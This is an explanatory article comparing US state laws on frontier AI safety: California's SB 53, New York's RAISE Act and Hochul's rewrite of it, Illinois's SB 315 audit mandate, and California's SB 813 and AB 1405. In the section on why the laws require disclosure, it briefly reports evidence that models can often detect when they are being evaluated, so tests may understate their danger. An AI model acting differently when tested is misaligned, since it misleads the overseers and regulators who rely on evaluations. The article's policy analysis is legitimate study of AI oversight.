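SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the law. The developer may not punish them or use a contract to silence them. If an employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, the developer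 must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. Other employees have only the protection of California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of legal violations.

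No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, from a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or that makes a prohibited false statement. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so they have duties under SB 53 but face no civil penalty for neglecting them, although their employees can still sue over retaliation.

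The act also creates a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. Wiener carried the proposal over from SB 1047. The consortium must deliver its plan by January 1, 2027, but the CalCompute section takes effect only if the legislature funds it. A separate clause overrides city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Two developers compared

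Suppose two independent companies each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold. One had revenue of $100 million last year and the other had $600 million.

| Subject | $100 million in revenue | $600 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| Frontier AI framework | Not required | Must publish, follow and review yearly |
| Transparency report | Basic facts about the model | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
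| Risk from internal use | No report | Regular confidential summaries to the state |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Same |
| False statements | None about catastrophic risk | None about catastrophic risk or following its framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; must notify staff of their rights | Same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
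| Civil penalty under SB 53 | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Suppose each company finds, before release, that its model can give expert-level help in making a nerve agent. The larger company must do whatever its framework prescribes for that result and summarize the assessment in its transparency report. The smaller company can release its model without mentioning the finding, as long as its public statements are not misleading. SB 53 does not forbid either release outright. SB 1047 would have required both companies to hold back their models while an unreasonable risk remained, if each had spent more than $100 million on computing.

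SB 53's maximum penalty is a six-hundredth of the larger company's yearly revenue. At Jack Clark's early 2024 prices, the computing for such a model would have cost about $140 million, so SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of around $14 million for a first violation. But the final text of SB 1047 allowed penalties for safety violations only after harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty as soon as a large developer fails to publish a required document.

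### Passage and amendments

The state Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in May 2025, before Wiener added the disclosure duties, so the vote did not show unanimous support for them. An Assembly committee approved the expanded version 10 to 0. Wiener then narrowed it on September 5 to address opponents' concerns. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis that members received the following week, lists the changes.

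The most important change to the bill removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030. Wiener also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, including many of the outside specialists whom companies hire to test models. Risk assessments for internal use became confidential, and companies would have to report some kinds of incident only if they caused harm. The attorney general lost the power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

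The Assembly passed this version on September 12. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists 59 votes in favor, while a Senate analysis from the same night gives a provisional count of 45 to 7. The Senate accepted the changes 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had both campaigned for SB 1047, sponsored the bill with a newer group, the Secure AI Project. Labor unions, the University of California and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media, supported it. Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters. OpenAI, Google and Meta are not listed as supporters or opponents, but several technology trade associations opposed the bill. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright. The California Chamber of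 Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless Wiener amended it further, though they acknowledged that the September changes had improved it.

When he signed the bill, Newsom presented it as a model for other states while the country had no comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### Why require disclosure instead of setting standards

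Nobody yet knows which precautions work best, so a statute that prescribed specific ones might require the wrong ones. The working group described existing tests of AI models as improvised and less rigorous than tests in other fields. It also cited new evidence that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them, so a test may understate the danger. A test written into law in 2024 could have become unreliable within a year. Under SB 53, developers can improve their methods without waiting for the legislature, and officials and competitors can learn from each published framework. If one approach proves better, legislators can require it later, with evidence they lacked in 2024.

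Disclosure also makes voluntary promises enforceable. Several leading developers had published safety policies before SB 53, but no AI law in California required them to keep or follow those policies. In its letter of support, Anthropic warned that companies with increasingly powerful models could otherwise face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. A large developer now risks a penalty if it ignores its framework or falsely claims to have followed it.

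This protection is limited because a developer can rewrite its framework to promise less. It must publish and justify any material change within 30 days, but the attorney general cannot reject the new version merely for being weaker.

SB 53 places little burden on companies that already do this work. In a letter reproduced in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the Secure AI Project and its allies argued that the bill required little beyond existing voluntary practice. That also means the law may change little at the most careful companies. Its value lies more in stopping them from backsliding and in bringing less careful developers up to the same level of disclosure.

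### Objections from both sides

Advocates of stricter rules object that SB 53 lets companies write their own standards. A framework must describe how the developer approaches each of the ten subjects, but the law does not specify how dangerous a model may be or which safeguards are adequate. Companies even have an incentive to be vague, because they can be penalized for skipping a specific test they promised, but it is hard to prove that they failed to "consider appropriate testing." SB 53 states in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care," but none of its provisions requires them to.

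Supporters reply that publication lets outsiders compare companies and criticize weak frameworks. The working group expected a "race to the top" if companies disclosed their safety practices and third parties verified them, because departures from best practice would be visible and could attract scrutiny. It also thought developers with suspect practices would be the most vulnerable to lawsuits. A framework that omitted one of the ten subjects would also violate the statute. These replies show that SB 53 is better than no disclosure, but they do not fully answer the objection. The working group admitted that the effects of transparency are hard to measure. The race to the top also depends on independent verification, and Wiener removed the audits that would have provided it starting in 2030.

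Industry critics argued that paperwork would not make anyone safer. The Chamber of Progress said developers would spend time documenting speculative dangers instead of addressing demonstrable harms, and that published details might help attackers and competitors. Its letter partly describes earlier drafts, and the final law largely spares start-ups the burden the group objected to. The redaction clause addresses much of the concern about secrets. As for speculation, the working group pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm.

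Paperwork can contribute to safety if it changes a decision or if somebody acts on it. The duty to follow the framework could change decisions, because a company that has promised safeguards before release must put them in place. For anyone to act on the documents, the state needs staff to read them. California's Department of Justice told legislators that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year, and that it could not carry out the bill without new money. That estimate was for a draft that sent incident reports to the attorney general, but the final law still relies on that office to bring every penalty case.

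The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies also objected to fines of up to $1 million for what might be a clerical error, and wanted companies to have 60 days to correct violations. The law grants no such period, though it ties the size of the fine to the severity of the violation. The groups also complained that developers might not know all the facts about an incident within the 15 days allowed for reporting it. But the initial report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, and the developer can amend it later.

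Their best argument concerned the revenue threshold. SB 53 bases its main duties on the developer's size, even though a small company can train a dangerous model and the working group had itself cautioned against such thresholds, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Wiener's choice protects start-ups from costs they may struggle to afford, but the public learns least about the developers that may have the fewest resources for safety. The legislature conceded in the act's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that it may then need to pass another law.

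## New York's RAISE Act and its renegotiation after passage

New York's legislature tried to avoid the gap that California's revenue threshold leaves. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, covered developers based on their training spending and prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after legislative leaders agreed to replace most of the text with language from California's SB 53. The sponsors kept a few stricter provisions and gained a state office with power to write rules. The final law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

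### Bores, Gounardes and the first draft

Alex Bores, a Democrat who represents part of Manhattan in the State Assembly, introduced the bill on March 5, 2025. He had spent several years at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, and then worked at start-ups, including one that used AI to help banks detect money laundering. He also has a master's degree in machine learning.

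Bores gave the leading AI companies a draft in 2024 and a second that December, according to *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, an October 2025 article on the AI news site Transformer. Some companies responded in detail. Bores said venture capital groups in California declined to propose edits and later spent money trying to defeat the bill.

Bores wanted to legislate for a reason similar to Wiener's. AI companies had made safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and Bores thought they were violating the spirit of those commitments by releasing models without the right checks or public safety documents. He wanted a minimum standard that would still apply when a company had to meet a profit target or raise money.

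Andrew Gounardes, a Democratic state senator from Brooklyn, introduced the matching Senate bill three weeks after Bores. He had already passed measures to protect children on social media despite intense industry lobbying. His co-sponsors on the AI bill included two Republicans, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo.

Bores's first version, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was close to SB 1047. It required an annual independent audit and protected whistleblowers, including contractors and unpaid advisers. The maximum penalty was 5 percent of what the developer spent on computing to train its frontier models, rising to 15 percent for later violations.

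By June, months before Hochul began to negotiate, the sponsors had dropped the audit requirement and the whistleblower protections and replaced the percentage-based maximum penalties with fixed ones of $10 million and $30 million. Those amounts equal 5 and 15 percent of $200 million, so the change raised the maximum for developers that had spent less than $200 million and lowered it for those that had spent more.

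### The text that passed in June 2025

As passed by both houses on June 12, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) placed duties only on "large developers." These were companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. The definition did not depend on revenue, so it would have covered a company such as Safe Superintelligence, the start-up led by the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, if it trained at that scale before it had a product to sell.

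The bill defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train. A model made from a frontier model by knowledge distillation also counted if the computing cost more than $5 million. In knowledge distillation, a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

Lapowsky reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that supporters of the distillation clause wanted it to cover companies like China's DeepSeek. But a company still had no duties until its total spending on frontier models passed $100 million, so a firm that distilled one model cheaply would have been exempt.

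The central provision prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm." Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. If a person misused the model, the developer was responsible only if its conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could have prevented it.

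If a developer's tests showed that its model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the June text would have allowed the company to release the model only after adding safeguards that reduced the risk to a reasonable level. The same rule would have applied to most use inside the company, because the bill defined such use as deployment.

The bill also required large developers to publish a safety and security protocol describing "reasonable protections" that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm. The attorney general could therefore have challenged a company for writing a protocol that was too weak or for not following it. Unlike the final version of SB 1047, the bill allowed penalties before anyone had been hurt.

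### Hochul's rewrite

The Senate passed the bill almost unanimously, according to *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor’s desk* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But Open States, a legislative tracker, shows that the bill did not reach Hochul until December 9. Hochul routinely uses chapter amendments, which are changes that a New York governor negotiates after a bill passes. MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) put her use of them at roughly one bill in seven, a higher rate than any predecessor's.

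In an unusually thorough rewrite, Hochul's office sent legislators a draft that crossed out the whole bill and replaced it almost word for word with California's SB 53. Some of the copied language remains in the final law, including a finding that lists wildfire forecasting among the benefits AI may bring to New Yorkers.

In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected that the June text imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Tech:NYC, a trade group for the city's technology companies, wanted New York to follow California for a different reason. Its president, Julie Samuels, argued that two large states with similar rules would in effect create the national standard that Congress had not. Lapowsky's anonymous sources said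 that Hochul's draft went further than Tech:NYC had requested, because the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording.

Both sides had raised money for Hochul's 2026 campaign. David Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reported recent fundraisers by a Tech:NYC representative's organization and by Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who opposed the bill. Lapowsky reported that a fundraiser held by Bores brought in $250,000. A spokesperson for Hochul said donations had no effect on government decisions. The timing made critics suspicious, but it does not show that money decided the outcome, because there were donors on both sides.

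City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported that legislators first took the rewrite as a final offer and would not accept it, and that a veto looked likely unless Hochul compromised. She held the stronger position because the bill would have died if she had taken no action by the end of the year. But a veto would have been awkward because she was publicly criticizing Washington for failing to regulate AI, and President Trump had just signed an executive order against state AI laws.

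They reached a deal within days, and Hochul signed the June text on December 19. In January, Bores and Gounardes introduced the agreed replacement as A 9449 and S 8828, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The June text was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after it became law. Based on those dates, this stricter version was briefly in force before the replacement postponed the act to 2027.

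### What changed, clause by clause

The final law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the June text and replaces it with one based on California's definitions.

| Subject | June 2025 text | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in revenue in the preceding year |
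| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk is unreasonable | No general prohibition |
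| Safety plan | Reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce risk | A detailed account of how the developer handles ten subjects |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Incidents covered | Events showing an increased risk of critical harm | Mostly events that have caused harm |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Agency receiving reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
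| Registration | None | Disclosure statement at least every two years |

Under the new coverage test, heavily funded companies with little revenue are exempt from the main duties. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) notes that the test may also exclude Chinese developers, though not a giant such as Alibaba. But the final law has no cost test, so it avoids a flaw that the June test shared with SB 1047. The June test's fixed $100 million cost minimum would have exempted larger and larger models as computing got cheaper.

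It also gives smaller frontier developers the same light duties they have in California, whereas the June text gave them none. Neither state imposes civil penalties on these developers for neglecting those duties.

The sponsors' best-known success was restoring the 72-hour reporting deadline after Hochul had proposed California's 15 days. The period begins when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot delay the report by prolonging its investigation. California's 24-hour deadline for imminent danger also applies.

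But the shorter deadline applies to fewer events. The June text would have required a report when a model's weights were stolen, even if nobody was hurt, as long as the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The final law uses California's definition, which counts theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury, so the state may not learn of a theft until someone has been hurt.

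Two small wording changes made New York's requirements for a safety framework stricter than California's. Under New York's law, a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's law requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. A regulator could use New York's wording to challenge a vague framework, but the wording does not make a weak safeguard illegal, as the June requirement of reasonable protections might have.

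The final law cut the penalties by 90 percent. For a company with revenue just above $500 million, the maximum for a first violation fell from 2 percent of annual revenue under the June text to 0.2 percent. The final law also no longer expressly allows the attorney general to seek a court order under the act, though another state statute allows such orders against businesses that repeatedly break the law.

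The final law is stricter about false statements. The June version prohibited only knowing falsehoods or material omissions in documents required by the act. The final law prohibits any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

New York did not copy SB 53's protections for employees who report catastrophic risks. Employees in New York must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

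### The office in the Department of Financial Services

The law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates New York's banks and insurers, to receive incident reports and developers' confidential summaries of risk from internal use. A developer may submit the summaries less often than every three months if the office agrees. The office can pass reports to other agencies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. From 2028, it must also publish an annual report with anonymized information about incidents and any recommended changes to the law.

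The New York office's most important power is to make rules. It may, for example, require developers to send it their frameworks or provide more information after an incident, so the state can expand what companies disclose without passing another law. California's disaster agency receives incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no comparable authority to add disclosure duties. New York's office could not easily use its power to restore the prohibition on unsafe releases, because the act authorizes rules that implement its provisions, and the legislature removed that prohibition.

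Developers will pay for the office in proportional shares. California's Department of Justice had warned that it could not enforce SB 53 without new money, and New York's fees keep its office from depending on the annual budget. The RAISE Act does not specify how many people the office must employ or what technical expertise they need.

Each large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement giving its legal and business names, its addresses and three contacts for official inquiries. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of at least 50 percent. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other reported information changes. The office will publish the names of the developers that have filed.

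A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file. This is the only flat prohibition on deployment left in the act, and it depends on whether the developer has filed rather than on how dangerous the model is. After a hearing, the office can charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file, plus any fees owed. The filing requirement takes effect with the rest of the act on January 1, 2027.

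### Was the weaker law worth signing?

Bores and Gounardes presented the agreement as a victory. Bores said it showed that SB 53 was a first step and "not the ceiling on AI safety" that some in industry had claimed it was. Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a press release from Gounardes's office, emphasized the new regulator, the 72-hour deadline and the higher fines for repeat violations.

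Without a deal, Hochul would probably have vetoed the bill and its supporters would have tried again in 2026. Bores had said of the choice between state and federal law that "the optimal version is one that exists," and the same reasoning favored accepting Hochul's terms. The deal also left the legislature free to pass a stricter bill later.

Critics argued during the negotiations that copying SB 53 would achieve almost nothing, because the largest developers already had to obey California's law. A duplicate would mainly let New York's attorney general punish them too. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing that draft and vetoing it. Even after the signing, Berman and Oberfield, two lawyers at the New York firm Bond, Schoeneck & King, wrote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025) that the law did not go substantively further than California's.

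The critics gave too little weight to the office, which was not in the template Hochul used and can add to what developers disclose. But they were right about the prohibition on unsafe releases. Under the final law, as under SB 53, a company that finds a serious danger may still release the model unless its own framework promises otherwise. The June text would have restrained developers with lax frameworks, whom disclosure restrains least.

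The prohibition had weaknesses too. *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, objected that it gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion over what counted as an unreasonable risk. A court would have made the final decision, but the bill offered it little guidance, whereas SB 1047 had at least listed four considerations for judging reasonable care. The attorney general would also have had to prove the danger of something that had not yet happened, using evidence held mostly by the developer. Hochul's complaint about specificity therefore had some merit. She could have defined the standard more closely, but her draft removed it.

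### Industry's objections

Industry groups directed most of their published criticism at the June text. The Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, two technology trade groups, asked Hochul to veto it. After she signed the compromise, Tech:NYC (2025) called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy."

Some of the earlier objections still apply to the final version. The Chamber of Progress had told Hochul that the bill lacked a clear rationale or a concrete public benefit. That complaint is harder to dismiss now that the law adds less benefit, since it mostly repeats duties companies already have in California. Companies must still register, disclose their owners and pay for a second regulator. New York also allows only three days to report an incident, while California business groups had complained that 15 days might be too short to learn the facts.

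The reporting burden is modest because the first report can be as brief as California's and the developer can amend it later. The act sets no dollar limit on the fees, but they can cover only the cost of administering the act. If the office cost $2 million a year, as California's Department of Justice estimated for its own work, and five developers split the cost equally, each would pay $400,000 a year.

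The office's rulemaking power poses a larger problem for companies that supported the compromise because they wanted uniform rules. They accepted a text close to California's, but the office can add reporting and publication requirements that California does not have. The sponsors wanted that flexibility so that New York could respond as the technology changed, but developers trying to run one compliance program across the country may eventually face different rules in the two states.

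## The case for outside audits: Illinois's SB 315 and California's 2026 laws

SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, makes Illinois the first state to require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor. Every year, starting in 2028, the auditor will check whether the developer followed its own frontier AI framework and the act's disclosure rules. In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two laws that set standards for outside evaluators and auditors but do not require any developer to hire one.

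MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had failed to get an audit requirement into the earlier laws. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the sponsors of SB 53 and the RAISE Act dropped the audit requirements from their bills before passage.

### Why disclosure may need a check

Under the California and New York laws, a developer writes its own framework, runs its own tests and reports on its own compliance. Someone who reads the redacted public report cannot tell whether the company ran the tests it describes. The attorney general can sue over a false statement but first needs a reason to suspect one, which an employee might provide at some risk to their career. An auditor checks every year, whether or not anyone has complained, and sees records that the public does not. In a press release from the Illinois Senate Democrats, Steve Wimmer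 of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, said that SB 315 "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure."

An auditor examines the company, mainly through its records and procedures, while an evaluator tests the model, for example by trying to get it to explain how to make a nerve agent. Illinois requires only an audit. All three states make large developers describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risk, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that each company sets this policy for itself. A developer can therefore comply while using outside evaluators sparingly, as long as it says so.

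The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, which governments made safer without banning. According to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), he said the dangers were no longer theoretical, and cited what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and an AI-assisted attack on a city's water utility. These examples support regulating AI in general better than this act, because SB 315 covers only catastrophic risks, and covers cyberattacks only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight.

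### From a copy of SB 53 to an audit law

Mary Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor, and Didech are Democrats from the suburbs north of Chicago. Each had already written a frontier-model bill. Edly-Allen introduced SB 3312, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), on February 3. It followed SB 53 so closely that one clause still referred to reporting incidents "to the State of California." It had California's 15-day reporting deadline and a plan for a public computing cluster called ILCompute. It did not require developers to undergo an audit.

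Didech's Illinois bill, HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, was considerably stricter. Like Utah's HB 286, it covered both catastrophic risk and the protection of children who use chatbots. It provided for third-party audits and prohibited a large developer from using or deploying a frontier model if doing so would pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk. A developer would also have had to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt.

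The final act keeps the structure of Edly-Allen's bill and adds an audit requirement, as Didech's bill had proposed. It also takes the 72-hour reporting deadline, the registration requirement and the higher penalty for repeat violations from New York. It leaves out Didech's prohibition on unsafe deployment, his rules for chatbots and his broader definition of an incident.

The sponsors put this text into an existing bill. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that SB 315 cleared a Senate committee in March 2025 and then stalled. On May 11, 2026, Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced its entire contents. Because the bill had already been through the early stages, the Senate could pass it on May 21, after adopting three more of her amendments. The vote was 52 to 5, and all five opponents were Republicans. The House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27. The Republican leaders in both chambers, John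 Curran and Tony McCombie, signed on as co-sponsors.

The votes were probably near-unanimous in large part because the bill would change little for companies that already complied with California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, so legislators could vote for it without defying the companies it would affect most. The main dispute was over the audit. TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, objected to it in committee the day before the Senate vote, but the sponsors had put off the first audits until 2028, which gave companies time to prepare.

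Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed the act on Monday, July 6, 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives the date as July 7, but WTTW's report has a captioned photograph of the ceremony on July 6, and Edly-Allen's press release also puts the signing on a Monday. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives July 6 too, as does Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

### How the audit works

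The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, requires audits of all large frontier developers, a term it defines the same way California and New York do. If a company first qualifies after the audit rules take effect, the requirement applies to it 90 days later. Smaller frontier developers are exempt, regardless of how dangerous their models are.

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which contains most of the disclosure duties. These closely follow California's. Developers must publish and obey a framework on the same ten subjects, issue transparency reports, send summaries of risk from internal use to the state, and avoid misleading statements. The rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them directly. But one of the ten subjects is how the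 developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so the auditor would check whether the developer followed its own procedures for doing so.

The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require the auditor to sign confidentiality agreements and read sensitive material on its premises, and it may limit note-taking and copying. These precautions are sensible for information that could help someone steal or misuse a model, but an auditor with few notes may struggle to support a critical finding.

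The auditor then writes a report that must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improving compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff the power to carry out its safety policies
- the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages conflicts
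- the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The assessment of internal controls covers more than whether a company's records match its promises. A developer might have followed its framework all year even though its head of safety had no authority to delay a release. The auditor would have to examine that weakness, which might not matter until the company faced a difficult decision.

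To keep audits independent, the act bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier-model safety. The state does not license or approve auditors, and a developer may choose a different one each year or keep the same one indefinitely.

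Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The act does not entitle either office to see the full report on request, so officials may know little more than the public unless they obtain the full report through a lawsuit or the developer volunteers it.

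### Start dates and penalties

The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers do not need a framework or an audit until January 1, 2028. Registration, transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblower protections all begin in 2027, so WTTW is wrong to give 2028 as the start date for the whole law. The first audit reports may not appear until well after January 2028, because the act requires a developer to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

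A large developer that fails to get an audit can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply to violations that California and New York also penalize, such as a developer breaking its own framework. Only the attorney general can bring a case. A critical audit report does not automatically lead to a penalty, but it could help the attorney general find violations. The act provides no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

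Illinois also adopted California's protections for employees who report catastrophic risks, which New York had left out, and lets those employees use the attorney general's workplace hotline. Large developers must publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. They must also renew their registration every year (every two years in New York) and share the cost of administering the act. Cities and counties may not regulate frontier models.

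Another clause lets developers comply by following a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* notes that Illinois, unlike California and New York, will accept a federal substitute only if it requires audits at least as strict as the state's own. So a federal law that covered only incident reporting would not qualify. Some proposals in Congress include audits or other outside verification.

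### What a compliance audit can miss

Suppose a company's framework says it will test each new model with 100 questions about making dangerous viruses and add safeguards if the model answers at least 90 correctly. Most biologists who study the test think a model scoring 40 could already give a novice serious help. The company's new model scores 85. The company records the result, summarizes it in the transparency report and releases the model without safeguards. Its auditor finds that the company ran the promised test and applied the published threshold, and certifies that it complied.

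A second company sets its threshold at 40 and also promises to repeat the test every month after release. Its model scores 45, so it adds safeguards, but it then misses two of the monthly tests. The auditor may well report a material deviation, giving the safer company the worse audit, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. The company could avoid the problem next year by dropping the monthly tests from its framework, as long as it published and justified the change.

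Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project policy director who helped shape the bill, acknowledged to WTTW that a company could do everything in its framework, have the evaluator confirm it, and "it's still a risky thing to have out in the world." He called the law a huge step forward, but wanted outsiders to evaluate the risks themselves and judge when a model is ready for release.

The audit would still help in the first company's case. The company's transparency report must summarize the results of its risk assessment, and the auditor can compare that summary with the original records. If the company had claimed that its model gave no useful help with viruses, the auditor could report the claim as misleading. Outside experts would then have accurate information to use in criticizing the threshold of 90, though the law would not make the company change it.

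Didech's earlier bill would have largely closed this gap. It would have required a developer to write a plan that, if carried out successfully, would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk. An auditor checking compliance would have had to consider whether 90 was a defensible threshold. SB 1047's audit would have raised the same question because it covered the duty of reasonable care. Illinois could pass an audit requirement partly because auditors no longer had to make that judgment.

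### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

SB 813 addresses the gap in another way, by establishing independent verification organizations. These licensed outside bodies are meant to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough, as well as whether it follows its own rules. Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator from Pleasanton and former congressman with a doctorate in mathematics, wrote the bill. He said in a press release that the law carried out one of the main recommendations of the expert panel on AI that Newsom had convened, which in 2025 had called for independent evaluation.

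McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's source as Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification. The January 2026 version would have created the California AI Standards and Safety Commission within the state's Government Operations Agency. The Senate passed that version 31 to 7 on January 27, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2026). By the time Newsom signed the bill on September 9, its title no longer mentioned the commission, and the agency itself was to direct the program. Wiener had made a similar concession in 2024, when he gave up the new regulator proposed in SB 1047.

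The signed law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will set requirements for the organizations' expertise, but participation is voluntary, and the developers with the weakest precautions have the least reason to volunteer. A voluntary system can still influence these developers if customers, insurers or investors start to expect verification, but nothing in California's earlier experience shows that they will.

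An assessment's value also depends on the standard the organization applies. CIO Dive, a trade publication, describes the organizations' job as assessing whether AI systems comply with state law. California law does not specify how safe a frontier model must be, so an assessment limited to legal compliance would miss the same problem the Illinois audit misses. The organizations would have to judge a model's risks directly to catch the first company in the example.

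AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic Assembly member from the San Francisco Bay Area, wrote the bill. Unlike Illinois's SB 315, it regulates auditors without requiring companies to be audited.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
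|---|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A yearly audit requirement | A framework for independent verification organizations | A registry of AI auditors |
| Must a developer hire an outsider? | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer | No | No |
| What it is meant to check | Whether the developer follows its framework and the disclosure rules | AI systems and models | Whether auditors meet professional standards |

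The two states' laws could support each other. Illinois has created demand for auditors, which California has not, but only California has set up a way to vet them. A developer could look for its Illinois auditor on California's registry, but SB 315 does not require it to.

### Objections and replies

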